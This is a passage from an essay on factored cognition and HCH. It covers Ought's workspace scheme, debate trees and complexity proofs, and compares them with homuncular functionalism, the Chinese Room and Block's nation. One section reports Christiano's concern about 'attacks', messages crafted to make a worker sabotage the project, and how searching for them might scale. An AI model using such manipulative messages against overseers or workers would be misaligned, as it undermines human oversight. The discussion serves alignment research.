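Ought set out to learn whether real people can do this. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, explained the rules in a series of talks in spring 2018.

### The rules of the workspace

In the scheme that Stuhlmüller presented for Ought, every question gets its own workspace, a page showing the question and any notes and answers so far. A worker can reply to the question, write on a scratchpad, or ask a sub-question. Each sub-question opens a new workspace, which goes to a different worker. As in the version of HCH with a budget, the worker who asks a sub-question decides how much of the budget it gets.

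A worker has about 15 minutes and knows nothing about the rest of the tree except what the question and the replies to sub-questions reveal. These limits are meant to make workers write down their thinking. Someone who spends a week on a problem builds up hunches without recording them, and a machine learning system can't learn to imitate what nobody recorded. If each person leaves after 15 minutes, they can pass on only what they have written. In its later primer, Ought added that explicit steps make it easier for people to supervise a language model's reasoning instead of judging only the final result.

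Stuhlmüller called the human worker a "stateless map from contexts to actions". A context is a workspace at one moment, and an action is a single step, such as asking a particular sub-question. "Stateless" means that the worker works without memory of earlier steps. After each action, the software produces the new contexts. If a worker asks a sub-question, for example, the software adds a reference to it on the parent page and opens a fresh page for whoever answers it. Two people who never meet can therefore take consecutive steps on the same page.

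### Multiplying 47 by 36

Suppose someone asks the tree for 47 × 36. Each row of the table shows a different worker. To keep the table short, a worker may ask several sub-questions at once.

| Worker | What the worker sees | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What is 47 × 36?" | Asks for 40 × 30, 40 × 6, 7 × 30 and 7 × 6 |
| 2 | "What is 40 × 30?" | Replies "1,200" |
| 3 | "What is 40 × 6?" | Replies "240" |
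| 4 | "What is 7 × 30?" | Replies "210" |
| 5 | "What is 7 × 6?" | Replies "42" |
| 6 | The original question, with the four products | Asks for 1,200 + 240 + 210 + 42 |
| 7 | "What is 1,200 + 240 + 210 + 42?" | Replies "1,692" |
| 8 | The original question, with the four products and their sum | Replies "1,692" |

Only workers 1, 6 and 8 see the original question. Worker 4 can't tell that 7 × 30 belongs to a larger multiplication. Worker 6 has to guess from the page why somebody wanted these four products. That is easy for anyone who learned long multiplication, but it might not be easy with a less familiar method.

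If the numbers had a million digits, the worker would see only "What is #1 × #2?", with a pointer to each number. "Why did the protagonist crash the car in book #1?" likewise fits into one line. Stuhlmüller expected that many workers would do clerical jobs, such as applying an instruction to every item on a list without knowing what the instruction or the items are.

Isolation makes mistakes hard to catch. If worker 4 replied "201", the later workers would get 1,683 unless one of them checked. In a tree of 1,000 workers who are each right 99.9% of the time, the chance that nobody makes a mistake is about 37%. Ought considered giving workers a command that returns a pointer to the whole tree, so that other workers could search it for errors. But those workers would also see only small pieces of it, so they might already need to be good at understanding large problems piece by piece, which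 is the skill the tree was supposed to provide.

### Estimates and questions about method

Stuhlmüller also showed how a tree might make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation of a quantity that nobody has measured. Suppose the question is how many loaves of bread a city of two million people eats in a day. The first worker asks for the least and the most bread a typical person might eat in a day, and for the weight of a light loaf and a heavy one. The answers are 50 and 200 grams per person, and half a kilogram and one kilogram per loaf. The city therefore eats between 100,000 and 400,000 kilograms, or between 100,000 heavy loaves and 800,000 light ones. Whoever combines the answers has to notice that the lower estimate comes from dividing by the weight of the heavier loaf.

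The people who answered "50 grams" and "200 grams" drew on what they already knew about eating. In a later comment, Stuhlmüller admitted "a bit of a sleight of hand" in such examples. A tree meant to far surpass its workers can't depend on what they happen to know. A Polish speaker can see at once whether two Polish sentences contradict each other. If nobody in the tree knew the language, the workers would have to build up the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of its phrases, which would take an enormous number of small tasks. Ought could accept so many tasks because it was counting on distillation to make running the full tree unnecessary. The harder part would be designing general procedures for learning and reasoning with concepts.

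For this reason, Stuhlmüller thought the most important sub-questions might be about method. Before attempting a problem, a worker can ask, "What approach should we take to problem #1?" The reply is a pointer, #2, and the worker asks for the result of applying approach #2 to problem #1. With a small budget, the approach to the bread question might be the one above. With a larger budget, the workers might compare several methods and decide to start from flour deliveries. They could also ask how best to look for approaches, and so on at higher levels.

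### A weak and a strong hypothesis

The weak form of the factored cognition hypothesis is that workers of this kind can do some tasks that none of them could do alone in the time allowed. The strong form is that they can do any task a mind can do. Such workers can multiply two very long numbers, which is enough to confirm the weak form, so the interesting question is how far beyond arithmetic their abilities extend.

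Ought went further than the weak form. It asked whether a tree can match what one person can do over time "for essentially all important tasks" and, if so, whether a large enough budget would let the tree outperform every other systematic way of solving problems. Ought planned to test this on tasks where failure seemed likely, such as exercises from the middle of a mathematics textbook.

Stuhlmüller later commented that the pieces should be "relatively small" and "semantically meaningful". If they didn't have to be meaningful, the strong form might be true for an uninteresting reason. If a computer could simulate a brain, a tree of workers could too, with each worker doing one line of arithmetic about one neuron. The tree would do everything the brain does, but nobody in it could follow the reasoning or judge whether it was sensible.

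### Explanations and debate trees

Rafael Harth has tried to state the hypothesis mathematically. In his version, an explanation of a statement $s$ is a list of statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$, plus the statement that together they imply $s$. Because the list includes this implication, anyone who doubts $s$ must doubt something on the list. For example, an explanation of "47 × 36 = 1,692" could list the four partial products, their sum, and the claim that these together imply the result.

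Harth applies this to debate, an alignment proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In his idealised debate, the first debater gives an answer and explains it. The second picks a statement from the explanation, and the first must explain that statement too. They continue until the first debater stops, and the judge only has to check the last statement picked. A second debater who doubts the multiplication might pick "7 × 30 = 210", and the judge could then ignore everything else.

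If we write down in advance how the first debater would explain every statement the opponent might pick, we get a debate tree, $T$. Each possible debate is a path $p$ through this tree, and its difficulty $d_h(p)$ is how hard the human judge $h$ would find the last statement on it. Harth sets the scale so that 1 is the most the judge can handle. The opponent looks for the hardest path, and the first debater chooses a tree in which even the hardest path is as easy as possible. The hypothesis for debate is that, for the correct answer to every question in some set $Q$,

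$$\min_{T}\,\max_{p \in T}\, d_h(p) \le 1$$

The weak and strong forms differ only in how many questions $Q$ contains.

Harth also proved which answers meet this condition. The result uses a collection of statements that grows in steps, starting with all those the judge can check directly. Each step adds every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements already in the collection. Debate can handle exactly the answers that eventually enter the collection. The proof assumes that both debaters are as capable as possible and that the first one is honest.

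HCH has no matching theorem. Its workers choose the splits themselves, and Harth saw no way to put their choices into a formula, so his hypothesis is simply that HCH answers every question in $Q$ correctly. A debater who knows the answer can pick the explanation that is easiest to follow, whereas a worker in HCH has to choose sub-questions before anyone knows the answer. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses a method that takes any finite list of primes and finds one that isn't on it. Most people can follow this when they see it, but someone who had never seen the proof might not think to ask for such a method.

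A large tree could make up for poor guesses by trying many splits. If one split in a million leads to an easy explanation, a worker who tries 100 at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, while ten million workers who try one each will find about ten. This helps only if somebody can recognise a good explanation among millions of bad ones, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for advice on where to live.

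Harth's formalism also doesn't address how much context to give a worker who sees only a fragment. One reader pointed out that a statement near the bottom of a debate tree often uses symbols defined higher up, so the judge can't check it in isolation. Harth replied that by "statement" he means the full claim, including whatever its words refer to, and not the string of words. That definition is reasonable, but a real worker receives the string, along with whatever background somebody decides to include.

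### How much a worker should read

Most of Stuhlmüller's examples are low bandwidth, with questions and answers a sentence or two long. In a high-bandwidth tree, workers would read and write whole pages.

Christiano argued for low bandwidth on safety grounds. In *Universality and security amplification*, he worried about "attacks", messages that make a worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Asking ten copies of the same person doesn't help, because the argument would convince all ten. A short message leaves less room for an attack. Christiano estimated that ten people writing one question every 30 seconds for a year would produce about two million. If they deliberately looked for dangerous questions, they might find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as by chance, so their search could be equivalent to testing about 100 million random questions.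 He would be surprised if a careful worker fell for any of these, but would not feel safe with $10^{30}$ questions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 100 million two-word phrases, so a limit of 100 million possible questions would greatly restrict what a worker could be asked.

Christiano hoped that splitting questions into parts would break up dangerous messages. He measured a question's complexity by how unlikely someone would be to come up with it at random. "When did this happen?" could be part of an inquiry into the Great Depression or one into the Spanish flu, so it is simpler than either inquiry. He calculated that if each question has 16 parts, a part is sure to be simpler than the whole as long as nobody who sees the part has more than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the whole. If the simplest attack is more complex than the smallest questions the tree needs, workers could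 split everything into harmless pieces. He expected someone to find a better definition of complexity.

Short messages also make the work easier to automate, because the same small contexts recur and the software can reuse a worker's saved action. Narrow contexts may even produce better-trained workers. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) compares language models that read the full record of a calculation with models that solve each subtask in a fresh context and pass back only the answer. With enough training examples, the full-record models caught up on new problems of the kind they had trained on, but they failed on somewhat longer problems, where the isolated models stayed accurate. A model that reads the full record can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier result that happened to equal the final answer throughout training. An isolated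 model can't learn this shortcut because the earlier result isn't in its context.

With low bandwidth, workers lose skills they can't put into words. Christiano's example is a translator who has a feel for French but can't explain it. If no worker may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the tree may only be able to recommend a dictionary. High bandwidth preserves more of this skill but makes messages harder to test for attacks and actions harder to imitate. Stuhlmüller guessed that the best bandwidth would be at least slightly higher than in his own examples.

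### Running any algorithm

Low bandwidth does not limit which algorithms a tree with pointers can run. Each worker can carry out one step of a Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can run any computer program. The worker needs only the machine's rules, its current state and the symbol at the current position. Pointers lead to the neighbouring symbols, so no worker has to read the whole tape.

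Ought demonstrated something similar with Affable, a prototype by the programmer Derek Elkins that saves human actions and reuses them. Elkins used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny language in which everything is a function but which can still express any program. He worked through two expressions by hand:

- $(\lambda x.x)(\lambda y.y)$ takes a function that returns its input and applies it to another such function. The result is $\lambda y.y$.
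- $(\lambda x.\lambda y.x)(\lambda w.w)(\lambda z.z)$ takes a function of two inputs that returns the first of them. The result is $\lambda w.w$.

After that, Affable could evaluate every other expression without human help, including ones that raise numbers to powers or never finish. Two examples were enough because Elkins followed a standard procedure that keeps a list of what each variable stands for. The next action depends on the form of the expression, such as whether it is a variable or a function. The details can stay behind pointers, so a saved action works whatever the pointers lead to. Only the second example requires the worker to look past $y$ on the list to find $x$.

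Stuhlmüller concluded from universality that if a tree fails at a problem, the reason is that its workers couldn't "come up with the program by composing short-term tasks", not that the tree couldn't run the right program. In Affable's case, Elkins knew the procedure before he answered the first question.

### What the complexity proofs assume

These arguments rely heavily on pointers, but plain HCH is powerful even without them if an idealised program replaces H. In the proofs that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published in 2020, this program can solve any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Hubinger first proved that plain HCH could then solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. In that proof, workers passed a Turing machine's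 whole tape along in their questions, so the tape had to fit into a message.

*Weak HCH accesses EXP* extends this to exponential time by having workers ask about one position on the tape at a time. To find out what the machine is doing after a million steps, a worker asks what state it was in one step earlier, which symbol it was reading, and which symbols were on either side. The machine's rules then determine what happens next. The workers who receive these questions ask about the step before that, and so on back to the start, where the answer is known. The questions stay short because a number with $n$ digits can refer to any of $10^n$ steps. Strong HCH can handle even longer calculations because workers can refer to the tape through pointers.

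This way of computing is wasteful because most workers would be answering questions that others have already answered. Each worker usually asks two or three sub-questions, so a calculation of 100 steps can need $10^{30}$ workers or more. Saving the answers would reduce that to about 10,000, since there are only about that many different questions.

The proofs also assume that training produces a perfect model. Readers of Hubinger's proofs objected that people are nothing like the idealised H. Nobody can multiply a trillion numbers, even though the problem is in P. People can, however, solve small cases of puzzles that have no known fast general method. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the question, but a worker's time is fixed at 15 minutes. The results do show that short messages alone don't prevent a tree from carrying out very long calculations.

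Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) have since proved a similar result for language models in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. A model that solves subtasks in isolation can carry out a calculation of $T$ steps while reading only the input and about $\log T$ further tokens (pieces of text) at a time. Numbering a trillion steps, for example, takes about 40 binary digits. A model that writes everything into one sequence would need room for the whole calculation. Splitting the task does not shorten the input, however, so it doesn't help the model find one important sentence in a long book unless the model has some way to look it up.

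### Who finds the algorithm?

In all of these proofs, a theorist supplies the program from outside. Developers can do the same for some practical tasks. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) describes a system that fixes the number of pieces and the size of the smallest piece before it starts. If it divides a million-token text into ten parts and keeps dividing each part into ten, the pieces are 1,000 tokens long after three rounds. Because nothing in the run can change the plan, the developers can prove beforehand that it will finish and calculate how much computation it will need. But somebody has to know that dividing the text is a sensible way to do the task.

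When nobody knows a good method, workers have to find one under the same limits as the rest of their work, for instance by asking Stuhlmüller's questions about approach. Christiano hoped that a small set of simple questions might be enough to form a "core" for reasoning, from which a large enough tree could build up everything else. He thought that, if amplification works well, this core was equally likely to be something researchers understand explicitly or something messier that a model learns from people. In either case, H's answers to those questions would fit into a giant lookup table, which could then replace H throughout the tree.

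## Whether the workers in the tree are homunculi

HCH as Christiano defined it has a whole person at every node. If a lookup table could replace H throughout the tree, the tree would answer questions with nobody intelligent inside it, which is what Dennett wanted from a team of homunculi. But someone would first have to supply the answers in the table. Lycan and Dennett meant their conditions for theories of the mind, so applying those conditions to HCH goes beyond what they claimed.

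### The three conditions applied to HCH

A part's capacities must be distinct from the capacity they explain. In HCH every part is a copy of H and can do everything H can do. The copy who looked up the car's fuel consumption could have advised the family about the train just as well, and would have given the same advice. Figdor recounts that the word "homunculus" first referred to the tiny, fully formed people whom thinkers in the Aristotelian tradition placed inside the embryo to explain how it could become an adult. The copies of H are homunculi of this old kind, exact miniatures of the sort that homuncular functionalists forbid. HCH also repeats a whole object in its parts. Figdor defends theories that repeat a capacity in the parts, but allows that repeating a whole object may be idle, since perhaps nobody can build a dog out of tiny dogs.

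The parts must also need less intelligence than the whole. In HCH, only the question and its background get smaller at lower levels. The H at the top knows about the grandmother, the two small children and the seventy euros, while the copy who looks up the distance sees only two place names.

Finally, the process must continue until no intelligence is left. The workers at the bottom of HCH consult nobody, but they still read a question, understand it and work out a reply, and HCH doesn't explain how. The ten-level tree that cousin_it described contains 1.1 billion people, a billion of them on the bottom level, so using it to explain how one person thinks would require assuming that many other minds.

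A defender could object that homunculi are jobs, not people. Lycan's public relations officer is just the job of passing a name to the motor routine. HCH does better if we count jobs, since looking up a distance is a different and much easier job than advising a family, and a database can do it. But every node above the bottom also involves choosing the sub-questions and weighing the replies. Splitting "What would driving cost?" into distance, fuel consumption and petrol price is a narrower task than splitting the family's question, yet whoever does it has to know what makes driving expensive, and may forget the tolls. In Christiano's equation for HCH, $H$ just stands for whatever the person would do. A theorist could discharge the homunculi by writing out instructions for each of these jobs, as schools do for long multiplication, but then the instructions would provide the explanation and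 the tree would no longer need $H$.

### Extending intelligence without explaining it

HCH therefore doesn't explain intelligence, but its supporters can reply that nobody meant it to. Christiano wanted to define what a person would conclude with enough help, and Ought (2018) said it aimed to capture a way of reasoning that people would endorse, rather than how people reason in daily life.

This reply explains only the intelligence that the tree starts with. Any ability that the tree has and H lacks still needs an explanation. Sometimes there is one, as with long multiplication, which breaks down into steps that a machine can do. Nobody has listed such steps for getting from no calculus to general relativity, which Christiano guesses a tree could do.

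### Workers who only follow rules

Suppose we tighten the limits on time and bandwidth. With 15 minutes and a page of notes, H can decide whether saving ninety minutes of travel is worth 70 euros. A worker with ten seconds and one line of text can't weigh this, so the tree needs a rule. The rule might value an hour of an adult's time at 15 euros and an hour of a child's at 10. For two adults and two children, ninety minutes are then worth 75 euros, which is more than 70, so the family takes the train. If the rule valued an adult's hour at 12 euros, ninety minutes would be worth only 66 euros, and the family would drive.

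The workers who do these sums need no more intelligence than a pocket calculator, so discharge succeeds. But they would have multiplied by 12 as readily as by 15. The decision now lies in the choice of multiplier and in the earlier choice to count only hours and euros, and not, for example, whether the children get carsick.

Ought expected much of the work in its trees to be like this, and acknowledged the resemblance to "good old-fashioned AI", which tried to produce intelligence by writing out explicit rules. Ought hoped to succeed where that approach had failed, and saw its main advantage as being able to accept exponentially large computations. That advantage helps much less if the old programs failed because nobody knew which rules to write than if they failed for lack of computing power.

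### The dilemma of rich and thin workers

Call a worker "rich" if their own judgement affects the answer, and "thin" if they only apply a rule. The two cases together make a dilemma:

1. At each node, either the worker's own judgement helps to determine the output, or the rules and the material on the page already settle it.
2. If the worker's judgement helps, the tree relies on intelligence that it doesn't explain.
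3. If the rules settle the output, a mechanism could do the job, and the worker's own intelligence contributes nothing.
4. So no node can both be free of unexplained intelligence and make use of H's.

The dilemma combines Dennett's demand for discharge with Christiano's definition of HCH, though neither of them proposed it. It matters because the case for the tree gives reasons to want both thin and rich workers. Small, simple tasks are easier to imitate and check, which favours thin workers. But the hope that the tree will share H's aims depends on H's judgement having some effect, which requires rich workers.

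A middle setting, such as Ought's 15 minutes, doesn't answer the argument if the goal is to explain intelligence. Each worker exercises less judgement, but that judgement is still unexplained, and more workers exercise it. Premise 2 is no objection, however, for someone who only wants to extend H's intelligence, and a middle setting may be exactly right for that purpose. For example, deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious takes some judgement, but little enough that a developer could collect thousands of examples and train a model on them.

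The tree could also mix the two kinds of worker, with H setting the value of an hour at the top and clerks doing the sums. The clerks would contribute nothing of their own, but the result would still reflect H's judgement, because H chose the rule they follow. This works well when H can see what the rule will do. In the family's case, H can check in a minute that 15 euros leads to the train and 12 to the car. It works less well if the rule is one of thousands in a long calculation that nobody sees as a whole.

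Because of this dilemma, HCH cannot explain intelligence while relying on H's. It might still extend intelligence, but that depends on whether many small judgements can add up to a large one, which no argument about homunculi can settle.

### The stadium and the Chinese Room

Even if thin workers produce good answers, it is unclear whether anyone or anything in the tree understands those answers. Philosophers and one science fiction writer imagined similar cases decades before HCH, so they did not make the comparisons with the tree themselves.

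In Dneprov's story *The Game* (1961), 1,400 people gather in Moscow's Lenin Stadium for a game that the organiser warns will be ruined if anyone gives up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, each player repeatedly does a small calculation on binary numbers from a neighbour and passes the result on. The next day, the players learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of machine thinking is not thinking.

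The players are mathematics students, but the game uses almost none of their mathematics. They are thin workers, and the knowledge of how to translate Portuguese came from whoever wrote the program.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) replaces the crowd with one man. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that one text is a story and another contains questions about it. The story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and the question might be whether he ate it. Searle's replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. He concludes that following a program is never enough for understanding.

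The best-known objection is the systems reply, which grants that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Searle argues that "if he doesn't understand, then there is no way the system could", because the system is just a part of him.

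That inference is weak, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's thumb can be six centimetres long, for example, though the man is not. Searle's stronger point is that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. Margolis similarly worries that nothing in the face recogniser's zeros and ones makes them about Aunt Vera.

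Searle's Chinese room resembles a tree of thin workers, such as people who judge Polish sentences without knowing Polish. It is a poor model of a tree of rich workers, because the copy of H who compares train fares knows what a train is. Searle insisted that the room contains no understanding at all, so his example has no bearing on whether many partial understandings can combine into a fuller one.

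Memorising also works differently in the two cases. Suppose one person did the work of every rich worker in turn and remembered all of it. Unlike the man in the room, this person would have read thousands of meaningful questions and answers about one problem, and might well come to understand it. No one in the tree understands the problem because the workers are isolated from one another and because there is so much to read.

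Trusting the workers' own judgment about the tree is also risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a thought experiment by David Cole (1984) in which each of a person's neurons is conscious and aware of what it is doing. These neurons would find it incredible that together they produce someone who understands English. Similarly, a worker who doesn't know what a calculation is for can't conclude that the tree doesn't know either.

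Searle's argument gives no reason to doubt that a tree could answer well, because he assumes that the replies are perfect. The main question about factored cognition is whether a tree could produce such replies.

### Block's nation

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block is more concerned with experience than with language. He argues against the view that a mental state such as pain is defined by its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. Block imagines a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. A card on the wall shows the system's current state, and lights show input from the senses. One man's only task is to press button 191 and change the card to "M" if light 17 comes on when the card reads "G". Other men handle the other combinations. If the rules describe you correctly, the body behaves just as you would.

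This might take a billion little men, so Block then gives the job to the people of China, who work for an hour by two-way radio, with satellites in place of the card. He finds it hard to believe that the nation would feel anything when the body winces. He argues that the best explanation of the wince is that someone designed the system to imitate you.

Defenders of the view Block attacked could rule such systems out. To exclude swarms of bees, Hilary Putnam had proposed that nothing capable of feeling pain can consist of parts that could themselves feel pain. This rule would also exclude HCH, since its parts are people. In Block's counterexample, people much smaller than an electron fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. If you lived among this imitation matter for a few years, eating its plants and breathing its air, your body would come to consist mostly of it.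 Block thinks you would feel pain as before, even though your smallest parts now contained crews of intelligent beings.

Block concludes that having minds among the parts matters less than how those minds contribute to the whole. The crews need all their skill to make a ship move like an electron, but their opinions don't affect yours. The same goes for the little man with the "G" card and for the clerk who multiplies 1.5 by 50. A rich worker's opinions, however, do affect the tree's answer. When H decides that ninety minutes are worth 70 euros, that decision is part of the tree's own reasoning, so neither of his examples matches HCH with rich workers.

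Block's suspicion about imitation doesn't apply to the tree's competence, because imitating H couldn't explain how a tree solved a physics problem that H couldn't solve alone. His doubt about whether the tree has experiences remains, but a tree that feels nothing could still give good advice about trains.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Some philosophers have tried to overcome intuitions like Block's by imagining a brain being changed in small steps. Tom Cuda published an argument of this kind in 1985. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, lists Cuda's among several earlier versions and develops the idea in detail.

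Suppose that a silicon copy of your brain would have no experiences, and that your neurons are replaced one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Your behaviour would stay the same, but your experience would either vanish all at once when some particular neuron was replaced, or fade gradually. Chalmers finds a sudden disappearance hard to believe, because replacing a single neuron would then end all your experience. If experience fades instead, then halfway through you might be at a basketball game, praising the players' bright red shirts while seeing only a faint pink. You would be conscious and thinking clearly, yet wrong about nearly everything you were experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the silicon copy is probably conscious, though he doesn't call the argument a proof.

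In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen argues that people can resist the argument if they think consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain activity as a whole.

The argument doesn't seem to depend on silicon. If people could do the neurons' jobs fast enough, the same small steps would lead from your brain to something like Block's nation. Chalmers makes the related point that it may be hard to believe such a population could be conscious, but it is just as hard to believe that $10^{11}$ neurons could be, even though they are. Block's partial answer was that we know brains can have experiences because we have brains, and we have no such evidence about nations.

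Cuda's and Chalmers's argument covers only systems that copy a brain's organisation in fine detail. A tree whose workers simulated every neuron might come close, but an ordinary tree of questions and answers is not organised like any brain, so the argument gives no reason to think it has a mind.

The same small steps could defend thin workers if no step lost anything. One H's week of thinking about a problem would be divided among workers with a day each, then each day among workers with 15 minutes, and so on, and the thinnest tree should still be as capable as the original H. But each chip in the replacement argument does exactly what its neuron did because Chalmers stipulates that it does, and nobody can stipulate that 32 people with 15 minutes each will do what one person does in an eight-hour day. They may for some tasks, but for others the first division may already lose something that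 no later step can restore.

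## Tasks that may resist being split

A person who works on a task for eight hours can learn as they go, using in the afternoon what they worked out in the morning without having to read it first. Splitting the work into 32 separate quarter-hours removes that chance. Some critics of factored cognition think that no tree can do tasks that depend on this kind of learning. Others think the problem is that some skills can't be described, or that work is hard to divide well.

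### Concepts that take months to learn

Stuhlmüller's own example of a hard case was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. Students who reach it have already solved many easier problems and picked up concepts and rules of thumb. Workers with 15 minutes each would have to build the same understanding in writing, and Stuhlmüller wasn't sure how. He suggested they might start by translating the relevant passages into detailed records of what each statement means. Later workers could then ask whether one recorded statement implies another.

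Workers could also leave notes for whoever comes next. In the simplest scheme of this kind that Ought describes, H works on a problem $x$ for a short time, a fresh H continues from the notes, and so on. With three turns, the result is

$$f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, \text{blank page})))$$

where the number is how many turns remain and the innermost H goes first. This is much more powerful than a single session, but only if each worker can read the notes in the time available. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 3,750 words in 15 minutes and then has no time left to think. Half a textbook is far longer than that, and students who only read it usually can't do the exercises.

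In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this worry into a challenge for Christiano. He asked how any number of workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each knew arithmetic, lived for one day, and could just about understand algebra by the evening. Hessian-free optimisation trains neural networks using both the slope of the error and its curvature, meaning how the slope changes as the network's weights change. For a network with a million weights, the full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, would have a trillion entries, so the method never writes it out and only calculates its effect on one direction at a time.

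Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation because he knew of no everyday image of it that an engineer could work with. People can grasp a second derivative, by comparison, by thinking of a car speeding up. Somebody who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent such an image for Hessian-free optimisation. He suspected that the workers could succeed only by running a program they didn't understand, like a dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

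Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle the matter was by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning at the time, so he hoped that he and Yudkowsky could find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test those. He also granted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he believed that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time.

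Yudkowsky illustrated this belief with an imaginary network that plays Go and improves its move a little with each pass over the position. A developer could train a second network to produce in one step what the first reaches after 100 passes, then run more passes from there and repeat the process. This helps only as long as further passes improve the move. If the first network's play levels off at the standard of a good amateur, the later networks level off there too. Amplification likewise needs an H whose thinking keeps getting better when extended.

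Human thinking as a whole has kept getting better, since people did get from arithmetic to Hessian-free optimisation. But they did it with working lives of several decades, and although mathematicians write their results down, each new student still needs years to absorb them. This history is therefore evidence for Christiano's claim when workers live long, but little evidence for it when they live for a day. Yudkowsky thought the difficulty would ease in a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. As he understood the plan, the one-day limit existed because developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each took a month. HCH as defined allows H any amount of time. If every H had ten years, Yudkowsky's challenge would be much weaker, but the pieces would be too large to check and would take too long to collect as training examples.

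### Skill that nobody can put into words

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan often reached results without being able to say how. In one story, his friend Mahalanobis gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to $n$. The house numbers on one side of house $x$ have the same sum as those on the other side, and Ramanujan had to find $n$ and $x$ for a street of 50 to 500 houses. He answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction, and then he only asked himself which one.

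The mathematics is easy enough to follow afterwards. The two totals are equal when $x^2 = n(n+1)/2$, which is the same as

$$(2n+1)^2 - 2(2x)^2 = 1$$

So $(2n+1)/2x$ has to be extremely close to $\sqrt{2}$. The best fractions for $\sqrt{2}$ come from cutting short the continued fraction

$$\sqrt{2} = 1 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cdots}}}$$

which gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every other fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the puzzle for some street. The last one here gives 288 houses, with $x = 204$.

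A tree could find the 288 houses without any such insight by giving each of 451 workers one value of $n$ and asking whether $n(n+1)/2$ is a square number. But then nobody would know about the continued fraction or have an answer for a street with a billion houses.

Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, used this story to question Christiano's hope that HCH would know, roughly, whatever the computations it oversees know. Zhu asked whether HCH could match an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Mathematicians have confirmed almost all of Ramanujan's nearly 3,900 results, so Zhu accepted that step-by-step reasoning can check such results. But he doubted that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them, because no mathematician since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

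One answer is that the tree can use an intuition without reproducing it. Suppose the prover has made 1,000 conjectures and workers have proved 990 of them. The tree then has good reason to believe the next one. This fails when the intuition suggests claims that nobody can check, because the track record covers only checkable ones.

If the tree has to understand the prover rather than just trust it, workers must reverse engineer it. A commenter on Zhu's post thought this plausible, but said the work required might be very large and might grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the prover's computation. The workers might first need a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Another commenter suggested rejecting any computation that takes the tree more than a fixed multiple of the computation's length to understand. This would limit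 the work, but the tree might have to reject Ramanujan as a prover.

The researcher William Saunders preferred to picture HCH as a research team that studies how to split questions, tests its methods on workers, and writes a manual that every worker learns thoroughly. He disliked the common picture of a crowd of people hired online, each improvising an answer. He compared the trained workers to translators, who can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence they meet into German, even though nobody could write out the translations of every possible one.

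Saunders was writing mainly about safety, but his comparison answers part of Zhu's worry. A skill that nobody can spell out can survive in a tree if the workers already have it and a single use of it fits into one workspace. Ramanujan's flashes of insight were quick, so a tree of copies of Ramanujan would keep his gift. A tree of people without that gift is the hard case, because their manual would have to teach it and nobody knows how to write such a manual.

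One reader also objected that whoever writes a manual would have to foresee every serious problem of reasoning, which HCH was supposed to make unnecessary. Saunders partly agreed. He pointed out that people following a manual can still cope with a typo that would make a lookup table fail, but he accepted that the system needs some way to correct any mistake its reasoning might contain.

### Beliefs that depend on everything else

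The little man in Fodor's library needed only one volume to tie a shoe, but Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that no single volume could hold the instructions for the most intelligent kinds of thinking. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he explained that some mental processes, which he called "encapsulated", can't use most of what a person knows. For example, you blink when an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, even though you are certain they would never hurt you. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Encapsulation is one of nine typical features of what Fodor called a module, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*.

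Deciding what to believe or do is different. A chess player's next move may depend on the position, on what the opponent expects, and on whether the player is trying to win or just fooling around. Fodor compared this kind of thinking to science, where a fact from any field may turn out to bear on a hypothesis. Scientists also judge a hypothesis by how well it fits everything else they believe, for instance by whether it makes their beliefs as a whole simpler. A part of the mind that has access only to its own store of information can't draw on facts from any field or judge how well a hypothesis fits with everything else the person believes.

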